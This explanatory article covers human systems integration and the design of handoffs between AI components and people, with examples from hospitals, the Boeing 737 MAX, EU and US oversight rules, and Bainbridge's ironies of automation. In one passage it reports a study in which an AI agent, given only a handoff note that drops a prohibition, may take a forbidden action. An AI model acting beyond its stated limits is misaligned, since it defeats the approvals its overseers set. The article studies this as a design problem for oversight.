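# Human systems integration and the design of handoffs between AI and human decision-makers

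## What systems engineers mean by a system, an operator and a handoff

Human systems integration (HSI) is the engineering and management process of designing, staffing, training and testing the human elements of a system together with its hardware and software. The US Department of Defense says the goal is to "optimize total system performance (hardware, software, and human)", as quoted by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues in *Human Systems Integration*.

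Many systems now contain an AI component that shares a job with a person, so decisions have to pass between the two in what is called a handoff. For example, a nurse reads a computer's alert about a patient and decides whether to call a doctor, or an office worker checks and approves an email drafted by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks through other software). Engineers use vocabulary older than these AI components to design handoffs well.

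### From a need to a working system

*SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, a chapter of NASA's engineering handbook, defines a system as the combination of elements that together produce the capability to meet a need. The elements include personnel and procedures as well as hardware and software. Systems engineering is the discipline of taking a system from first idea to retirement.

A hospital may need its staff to learn sooner when a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Engineers turn that need into requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard for this work, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need with its constraints and conditions. One requirement here might be that the nurse in charge of a patient shall receive an alert within five minutes of a worrying blood result.

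The engineers next design the architecture, meaning the main parts and how they connect. The parts here are a model that scores patient records, a phone that shows the alert, a nurse and a doctor on call. The engineers also decide at this stage which tasks go to people and which to machines, a decision called function allocation. DAU's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, guidance from the university that trains the US military's buyers, tells engineers to divide the system's requirements among hardware, software and human functions. The team then builds or buys the parts, joins them and tests the result.

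NASA divides testing into verification, which shows that a product meets each written requirement, and validation, which shows that it achieves its purpose with typical users in the place where they will use it. The sepsis alert could easily pass verification but fail validation. The message could reach the phone in four minutes every time, as required, but not help the patient because the nurse is gowned up in an isolation room and cannot touch the phone.

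Operation follows testing. In *Life Cycle Stages*, Yokell, Endler and Roedler divide a system's life into concept, development, production, utilization, support and retirement, and note that a system can be in several stages at once. The hospital may run the alert on one ward while engineers are still adapting it for another.

The order of the steps matters mostly because of money. In a cost curve that NASA reproduces, a project spends about 15% of its costs during design, but the design commits about 75% of what the system will cost over its life. NASA says the numbers vary from project to project, but the pattern explains why it wants the roles of humans, hardware and software defined in the earliest phase. A hospital that works out what the nurse is supposed to do only after the software is finished will have lost most of its cheap options.

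### What the boundary decides

The system boundary separates what the engineers must specify, design and test from what they take as given. The Open University's *System boundaries* gives a hospital example in which one system monitors patients and another holds their medical records. Moving the boundary to include both creates a larger system that can check whether a heart problem in someone taking a common drug comes from an allergy already on file, which neither system could do alone. Adcock, Wells and colleagues write in *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals* that identifying a system and its boundary is ultimately the observer's choice.

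If engineers draw the system boundary around only the sepsis software, they are responsible for giving the hospital a correct alert, and the ward is responsible for what happens afterwards. If they include the nurse too, they also have to specify and test how many patients one nurse covers, what training the nurse has had, and what happens when three alerts arrive together at four in the morning.

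ISO/IEC/IEEE define an operator as an individual or organisation that performs the operations of a system. According to a note to the definition, an individual operator, combined with knowledge, skills and procedures, can count as an element of the system, so whoever draws the system's boundary decides whether to include the operator. For handoffs, it is useful to define "operator" a little more broadly, as a person whose actions or decisions the system needs to do its job. This definition includes a doctor who reads an AI's recommendation.

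According to NASA's *HSI Handbook*, engineers largely think of a system as hardware and software, even though the agency's own definition also includes personnel. HSI requires the fuller definition.

In a process plant, the boundary of a safety system can include a person. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* describes an operator who sees pressure rising in a reactor and a leak at a flange. An alarm sounds at 9 bar, below the level at which the plant would shut down automatically, and the operator presses the shutdown button. Guidance in the international safety standard for such plants treats everything needed for a manual action like this as part of the safety function, and gives the pushbutton as an example. The article takes "everything" to include the operator's procedure and training, so engineers must validate those as well. The clause it quotes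 does not mention training, but the button seems unlikely to work as a safeguard if the operator has not been trained to use it.

### Five kinds of handoff

A handoff is the transfer of a decision, or of responsibility for it, between an AI component and a person, in either direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the word differently, to mean the transfer of decisions about AI research from a company's staff to AI agents. Many handoffs happen inside decision-support systems, which inform, rank or recommend choices that a person then makes or approves.

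The sepsis alert is a form of advice, where the AI recommends something or raises an alert and the person decides. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts experiments on human-AI teams using categories from the psychology of work. Under these categories, an adviser offers expert support without authority over the person who receives it. The nurse is free to look at the patient and dismiss the alert.

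With deferral, unlike advice, the person doesn't decide every case. A program that reads breast X-rays might clear the plainly normal ones itself and leave the doubtful ones for a radiologist to decide. The radiologist may never see the images the program cleared, so any mistakes among them have to be found some other way.

In a takeover, a person assumes control of a task that the machine was performing. For example, when an airliner's autopilot disconnects because its airspeed readings disagree, the pilot flies by hand. People can also take over from office agents, which *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes from interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent without doing the work. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand what happens to an action already under way. If an agent has sent half a batch of invoices when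 the user steps in, it could stop immediately, finish the current step, or try to undo what it has done, and each option leaves the user with different problems to fix.

Approval means that the AI proposes an action and waits for a person's permission. For example, an agent fills in a payment to a supplier but doesn't send it until an accountant approves. Because the agent has done all the preparation, the accountant can approve the payment in a second, but may need to spend fifteen minutes checking the contract to find a good reason to refuse it.

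Delegation goes from the person to the AI, as when a manager asks an agent to arrange travel for next month's meeting. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and notes that agents act on vague instructions, which leaves them a lot of discretion. In this example, the agent may have to choose a hotel and decide whether it can move a clashing appointment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which responsibility and accountability transfer along with authority and the parties need clear roles and limits. The narrower definition leaves open who is accountable for a bad booking. Under the broader one, the parties have to settle that as part of the delegation, which takes more work at the start but probably causes less trouble later.

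One working arrangement can combine several of these. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes decision authority as a continuum and says that organisations need rules for when they can delegate it and when a person must approve. An AI purchasing agent might reorder printer paper on its own (delegation), wait for a person to sign off on orders above a certain sum (approval), and leave decisions about unfamiliar suppliers to the purchasing manager (deferral).

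### What has to cross

Whoever receives a decision needs the case, its context, some measure of the machine's uncertainty, the time left to decide, and a clear statement of who is now responsible.

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes what a software agent should give a person when it gets stuck and calls for help: the conversation so far, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task at the moment of failure, and a plain account of what the agent was attempting and why it stopped. The list is sensible and covers the case and most of the context, but it is more a proposal than a finding, since Xu's trial produced only three handoffs in 517 runs.

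Context also includes which actions are forbidden. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handoffs between AI agents in simulated office work. In a typical task, someone asks to share a resource, but the necessary approval is missing. The original record states who can give the approval, which actions are forbidden until then and what fallback is acceptable. The agent that finally acts sees only a handoff note, not the full record. If the note reduces a prohibition to a passing caveat, that agent can't tell that the action is forbidden, and neither could a person who had only the note.

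Xu's list omits uncertainty, time and responsibility, all of which matter. The same red banner may appear for a patient with a 55% estimated risk of sepsis and one with a 97% risk, though the nurse has good reason to treat them differently. A pilot has time to think if the autopilot disconnects at cruising height, but very little if it disconnects near the runway. If the payment agent has stopped and the accountant believes it is still working, the supplier goes unpaid, and each log shows the task as someone else's responsibility.

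The receiver also needs to be able to check all this quickly. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) treats handover as a transfer of responsibility under severe limits of time and attention, and cites research on junior doctors preparing to hand over their patients. The doctors were more likely to rely on memory for information that took longer to verify, and they made more errors as a result.

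### How to count right and wrong alerts

Three numbers describe how well a machine raises alerts, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the machine flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. The third is the share of alerts that are true, which statisticians call positive predictive value and computer scientists call precision. The nurse needs this third number to judge how likely it is that a patient flagged for sepsis has it.

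A machine can score well on sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong most times it sounds. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the hospital and 20 of them have sepsis, and suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The machine flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Of the 980 others it wrongly flags 10%, which is 98. The nurses therefore get 116 alerts, of which 18 are true, or about 16%. With *p* for the share of patients who have the condition, the general rule is:

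share of true alerts = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*. In an intensive care unit where 200 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same software produces 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts are true. A supplier's figure for the share of true alerts therefore means little unless one knows how common the condition was among the patients in the supplier's test.

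The hospital can also set a stricter threshold for alerts. Suppose this raises specificity to 98% and lowers sensitivity to 70%. For the original 1,000 patients, the nurses now get about 34 alerts, of which 14 are true. They are interrupted far less often, but the machine misses six patients instead of two. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the nurses do with the alerts and how many of the missed patients they would spot themselves.

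HSI therefore measures total system performance, meaning how well hardware, software and people together achieve the system's purpose. In Schwartz and colleagues' example of an air defence radar, the main measure is the probability of detecting a target, supported by separate measures of the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify what is on the screen. On the ward, if the nurses are worn down by false alarms and act on only two thirds of the true alerts in the first example, the alerts lead to treatment for 12 of the 20 patients. The software's sensitivity is still 90%, but the whole system's is 60%, plus whatever the nurses catch unaided.

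### Where designers disagree

People who agree on these terms still disagree about what to build. Some want a person to make the final decision whenever the stakes are high. Others prefer to design the person and machine as one team, or to use a calculated rule to send each case to whichever is more likely to get it right.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about people. A takeover protects nobody if the pilot cannot work out what is happening in the time available, and a human check on advice does little good if the checker seldom notices when a confident recommendation is wrong. Another question is whether combining a person with software improves results. A nurse with an alert should do better than a nurse without one, but a hospital paying for both will also want to know whether the pair does better than the software alone.

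## How human systems integration puts the operator inside the system boundary

Suppose a hospital uses software that sorts medical scans and flags the ones that may show disease. Engineers can draw the system as a box containing the AI model, a server and a screen, with the radiologist outside it as a user. They can also draw a bigger box that includes the radiologist along with the hardware, the software and the procedure for reading a scan.

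When the system boundary includes the operator, engineers must specify and test the human part too, as with the nurse and the sepsis alert. Staffing, skill, training, workload and error rates become design variables that engineers can set, measure and trade against each other. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) gives the equation "system = hardware + software + human" and says engineers should evaluate the three together because they work as a unit.

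People are hard to fit into a drawing like this because a radiologist, unlike a server, doesn't come with a data sheet. NASA concedes that humans, unlike hardware and software, are not subject to engineering processes, and that design engineers can predict only a little of how people will interact with a system in use. In practice, engineers design what surrounds the person, such as the screen, shift pattern and training, and then measure how the person performs.

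### A thousand scans a day

A hypothetical example shows what we learn by including the radiologist in the system boundary. The hospital takes 1,000 scans a day, and 20 of them show disease. The software flags 18 of the 20, along with 49 scans of healthy people, and clears the rest. One radiologist reads only the 67 flagged scans, confirms the disease in 16 of the 18 flagged patients who have it, and wrongly dismisses the other two.

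The software detects 90% of the disease. The total system detects 80%:

share found by the total system = share flagged × share of those confirmed = 18/20 × 16/18 = 16/20

The supplier can truthfully advertise 90%, but four patients a day go home undiagnosed because the software misses two and the radiologist misses two.

Only 27% of the flags are correct. At six minutes each, the 67 flags take 6.7 hours to read, nearly a whole shift, and 4.9 of those hours are spent on healthy people.

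Now suppose the engineers lower the threshold so that the software flags 19 of the 20 true cases, and the false flags double to 98. Reading all 117 scans at six minutes each would take 11.7 hours. If the hospital still has one radiologist with seven hours to spare, each scan gets about 3.6 minutes. If rushing reduces the share of true cases that the radiologist confirms from 89% to 80%, the total system would find about 15 of the 20, fewer than before the change, even though the software flags more of them.

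The hospital could avoid the rush by paying for another 4.7 hours of reading a day, which would raise the total to about 17. It could get the same result by leaving the software unchanged and training the radiologist to confirm 17 of the original 18 cases. Engineers who had left the radiologist outside the system boundary would never have compared these two options. The comparison slightly favors the software because it assumes that the radiologist confirms the nineteenth case as easily as the others. That case is probably faint, and the radiologist could well miss it too.

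Training can't raise the total above 18 as long as the radiologist sees only flagged scans. Finding the last two would mean reading the 933 scans that the software cleared. At six minutes each, that is 93 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 13 extra radiologists.

The Department of Defense has a formal method, human reliability analysis, for including people's mistakes in such sums. Analysts estimate the probability that a person will fail at a task under realistic conditions and use it to calculate the reliability of the whole system. The radiologist's probability of missing a flagged case is 2 in 18, or about 11%. That figure applies to a radiologist with six minutes per scan, so analysts should not keep using it after the workload has nearly doubled.

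Design changes can also move work onto people who had no part in the decision. NASA gives the example of the Curiosity rover on Mars, which carries a spectrometer and two cameras on a mast. Pointing them at the sun for too long can destroy them. The spectrometer's original design had a movable cover, but the designers removed it because they feared it would jam and leave the instrument useless. The teams on Earth then had to check every planned observation by all three instruments for "sun safety", at first by hand and in a planning process that was already short of time. Software later made the checks easier. Removing the cover may still have been the right choice, but it gave the operations teams years of extra work.

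### From MANPRINT to Instruction 5000.95

The idea of counting people as part of the system is older than the term HSI. A 1965 standard from one of NASA's centres described a system as a combination of personnel, equipment, facilities and procedures. But most projects concentrated on the technology and relied on training to deal with the people. Schwartz and colleagues write that the resulting systems were hard to use and maintain, needed a lot of staff and training, and carried a higher risk of catastrophic loss.

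The US Army responded in 1986 with a programme called Manpower and Personnel Integration, or MANPRINT, which made human considerations a standard part of systems engineering whenever the Army bought equipment. General Max Thurman described the aim: "We must quit manning the equipment and start equipping the man." The rest of the Department of Defense, other militaries and civilian agencies adopted the approach, and in 2003 the department made HSI mandatory for all its developments.

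A National Research Council committee reviewed the practice of human systems integration (HSI) in *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007). Its main conclusion was that HSI will be most effective only if everyone involved treats it as an integral part of the whole systems engineering process, from the first concept to retirement. The committee found that many systems had failed because their developers considered the role of humans only after problems appeared, when it was too late to make the necessary changes. It judged that early attention to users and their surroundings could improve performance by orders of magnitude, while attention that began at the testing stage could improve it by a few per cent at best. These are the judgements of experts who compared more and less successful projects, so the claim that early attention helps more is more believable than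 the estimates of how much.

The committee also criticised its own side, writing that HSI teams often insist on analysing everything when they should concentrate on risks that are both likely and serious. It thought fixing human requirements before anyone understands them was as risky as leaving them out, and recommended starting with broad capabilities and adding detail as the design develops.

NASA formally defined HSI in its engineering rules in 2013. Its current handbook, from 2021, defines the humans in a system as everyone who interacts with it, including those who maintain it, supply it and train others to use it. For the scan service, that would include the technician who installs each new version of the model. An update that doubles the false flags changes the radiologist's work as much as a staff cut would.

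Under the department's current rule, DoD Instruction 5000.95, issued in April 2022, programme managers must plan for HSI from the first user requirements until the system's disposal, analyse trade-offs among HSI's domains, and involve HSI specialists in the groups that write and review programme documents. A separate industry standard, SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), covers what contractors must do.

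### The seven domains

The Department of Defense divides HSI into seven domains. Manpower is the number of positions a system needs, such as one radiologist or two for the scan service. Personnel covers the aptitudes, knowledge and experience of the people in those positions. For example, a bank whose fraud software marks risky payments in red and safe ones in green needs reviewers who can tell red from green. The department's shorthand for manpower and personnel is "spaces" and "faces".

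Training gives people the skills for the job and helps them keep those skills. A social worker who receives an AI's risk score for each family could practise on past cases, including some in which the score was badly wrong. Human factors engineering fits screens, controls and tasks to people's senses, bodies and minds. The designers of a sepsis alert, for instance, must decide whether the nurse sees only a warning or also the blood results behind it.

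Safety and occupational health is about preventing accidents, injury and illness among the people who run and maintain the system. For example, software might advise a mine's controllers when miners can go back into a tunnel after blasting. If a gas sensor fails, the screen should show "unknown", not the last safe reading.

Force protection and survivability covers attack, friendly fire and other threats. An AI that recommends routes to a supply convoy could endanger the trucks if it needs a constant radio link that an enemy can trace. Its designers might store the maps on board and accept that the advice will sometimes be out of date.

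Habitability means living and working conditions, such as light, noise, temperature and sleeping quarters. Spoken warnings from an AI that monitors a ship's radar may be inaudible near the engines, and they may wake the crew of the next watch if they sleep in the next room.

A problem in one domain is often easiest to solve in another. The bank could test every applicant's colour vision, or it could add a symbol to each colour, which might take a designer an afternoon. A saving in one domain can also create work in another. The Department of Defense warns that assigning fewer people to a maintenance job can increase the training each person needs, because each has more to do. For such reasons, the National Research Council advised against studying each domain separately. One task analysis, a step-by-step account of what a person has to do, can serve human factors, manpower, training and safety.

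A 2017 collision at sea shows how failures in different domains can combine. According to NASA, the crew of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* were transferring control of the engines from one station on the bridge to another and accidentally transferred the steering too. The screens at both stations would have shown which station had the steering, but nobody noticed, and the helmsman thought it had failed. The ship turned into the path of a tanker and ten sailors died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had poor training and written procedures and were acutely tired, and that the touch-screen design made their errors more likely. The sailor at the second station had not slept the night before. Either more rest or clearer screens might have been enough to prevent the collision.

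Other bodies divide the subject differently. NASA has six domains: human factors engineering, operations, maintainability and supportability, habitability and environment, safety, and training. It has no separate domains for manpower and personnel because it doesn't have to staff a force as large as the military. Schwartz and colleagues list seven domains for the UK's defence ministry, which calls the field human factors integration. The British list includes a "social/organisational" domain, which seems useful for AI advice because whether a junior radiologist feels free to overrule software that the head of department chose has little to do with screens or staffing levels.

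Schwartz and colleagues explain that the number and names of the domains follow each organisation's existing structure, so the exact list matters little. A civilian buyer can probably start with human factors, manpower, personnel, training, and safety and health. The National Research Council considered these domains potentially as relevant to commercial products as to military ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

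Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. The crashes are a clear example of what can happen when designers assume how an operator will respond. The software involved was a fixed control function, not AI, but its safety depended on the pilots taking over.

Boeing had given the new model larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

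In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB examined how Boeing had assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training would be. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement, act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column, and be able to counter the movement with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for one, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing took these assumptions from guidance by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation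 Administration (FAA), and used them for all its models.

They also implied a time limit. According to NASA, an international panel that reviewed the aircraft's certification found that Boeing had allowed pilots four seconds to respond, one to recognise the fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. But the figures came from instructions to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before correcting it. The panel found no studies to support using them to predict how airline pilots would respond on an ordinary flight. It found a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

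Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots could feel the column grow heavy and see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate any cause, such as a faulty sensor, so the pilots never experienced its other effects. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to the whole failure as they had responded to this single symptom.

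In both accidents, a sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading, about 20 degrees above the other sensor on the Indonesian flight and 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian one. The captain's control column began to shake, the warning that a wing is about to stall. The crew also received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, and the Ethiopian crew had a general caution alert as well. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. According to the flight data, the motor was apparently on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more.

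A different crew had survived the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight. They also had the shaking column and the disagreeing instruments. They noticed the automatic movement after it had happened several times, switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. The procedure worked once this crew used it, but Boeing's assessment had relied on pilots to use it promptly. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

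The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which was a job for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Its findings therefore don't settle how much each crew contributed to its accident, but they do establish that nobody had checked whether pilots could pick out the right procedure when all those alerts went off at once.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not respond as assumed. It recommended the same for all other airliners certified in the United States and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together.

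The NTSB's remaining recommendations asked the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, and then to make them part of certification. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no way to evaluate the probability of human error in a particular design. The NTSB thought it likely that better methods existed by 2019, but manufacturers did not have to use them. NASA advises designers to write down every assumption about human performance and check it in human-in-the-loop tests, in which representative users perform realistic tasks with the system or a simulation of it. For an airliner, the representative users are pilots with the full range of experience found in the world's airlines, not only the manufacturer's test pilots.

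## The view that a person should make the final decision, and the case against relying on it

Boeing counted on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong. Many organisations that adopt AI now count on people in much the same way, letting the machine do what it does well while a person keeps authority over the outcome. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Lawmakers have adopted versions of the idea for uses as different as hiring and missiles. Critics reply that the person making the final decision often can't do the job.

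### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store of memories, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. The list seemed to offer a simple rule for function allocation, which was to give each task to whichever does it better.

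Several entries are now out of date. Software recognises many patterns better than people do, and organisations no longer rely on people to store large amounts of information. Those who want a person to make the final decision rely mostly on the last ability listed for humans, judgement.

Fitts's list assigns whole tasks, but a person and a machine can also share one. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways of sharing a decision with a computer. In the version most researchers now use, the levels are:

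| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
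| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Advice is level 4 and approval is level 5. The important distinction for this view is between levels 5 and 6. If the person is busy or unsure and does nothing, a level 5 system waits and a level 6 system goes ahead.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a machine can help at four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can choose a different level for each stage. In the sepsis alert, the software collects temperatures and blood results from the patient's record (acquisition) and turns them into a risk score (analysis), both with almost no human help. It then suggests calling a doctor (decision, at level 4), and the nurse makes the call (action).

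Suppose the hospital changes the software so that it pages the doctor automatically unless the nurse cancels within two minutes. The first two stages stay the same, but the last two are now at level 6. A nurse who is gowned up in an isolation room and can't reach the phone can't cancel, so every page will go out as if the nurse had agreed to it.

Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effects on people, such as their workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They accepted a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information if the machine was reliable, but advised more caution about automating decisions when errors have serious consequences. Their advice underlies the usual engineering version of the first view, in which the machine gathers and analyses information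 and a person decides.

Leaving the final decision to a person may achieve little if AI has shaped everything that comes before it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. CNN did not explain how the analyst had used the AI, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed to the error. But people made every decision, and they still came close to acting on a false report.

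### Reasons to keep a person in charge

One reason for a person to make the final decision is accountability. Unlike software, an official can explain a decision, lose a job over it or stand trial for it in a way that matters to a victim. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) recommends that armed forces require human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and set up independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI.

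Another reason to have a person make the final decision is that people know things the machine doesn't. A caseworker may know that a man missed his appointment at the benefits office because he was in hospital, which the office's database doesn't record. A famous example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the handful the system reported. Keating notes that people who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. His case illustrates the argument well, but it is weak evidence because he became famous for being right. To measure how much human judgement adds, we would also need to count the officers who dismissed true warnings.

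The last reason is that, in many people's view, someone who loses a job or a benefit is owed a decision by another person, who can listen to their side and answer for the result. This reason would still hold if software made fewer mistakes than caseworkers, though the argument from knowledge would be weaker. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. Under the main exceptions, they can still contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. A caseworker who approves everything on the screen doesn't give people the decision they are owed, because the caseworker hasn't listened to their side.

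### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies this view to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, assess credit or support the police. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The supplier must build the means of oversight into the system, tell the organisation using it what to put in place, or both.

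The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

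Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide every case. A system at level 7, which acts first and reports afterwards, could in principle comply if the overseer can follow its actions, reverse them and stop the system. The article also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. A company could train its staff about automation bias, and they could be fully aware of it and still approve every wrong answer. Whether such arrangements comply depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

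As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal duties into working procedures. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

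### Directive 3000.09

American policy on weapons leaves more room for interpretation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase. The Arms Control Association notes that neither version explains what an appropriate level is, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities.

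Other parts of the directive are more specific. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its screens must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The armed forces must test it under realistic conditions, against enemies who try to defeat it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

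The directive's exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. It therefore allows a person to supervise instead of deciding in some of the situations that leave the least time to think. For autonomous weapons in general, much of the human judgement comes earlier, when officials choose what to build, how to test it and where a commander may use it.

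This wording may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, and asked what would offset the risks if it sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. As of December 2026 it is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so this description follows the January 2023 text.

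Other military guidance is already moving toward higher levels of automation. Targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describe possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the principles, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice, but the phrase is loose enough to cover those future systems too.

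Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the problem to the metaphor of a "human in the loop". A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, in which signals travel from sensors to a controller and back to the motors, and engineers can extend the circuit to include a person. A system that recommends who gets a loan has no such circuit. Customers who are told that it has a human in the loop learn nothing about what that person sees or can change. Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase to greenwashing, and advise anyone who hears it to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

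### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on human supervisors comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge considered designers who think operators are unreliable and want to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate, and perhaps nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

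Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Experienced operators adjust a plant with few movements and bring its output smoothly to the new level, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is unlikely to be either.

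Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond to an alarm in seconds has no time to do so.

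Sustained monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

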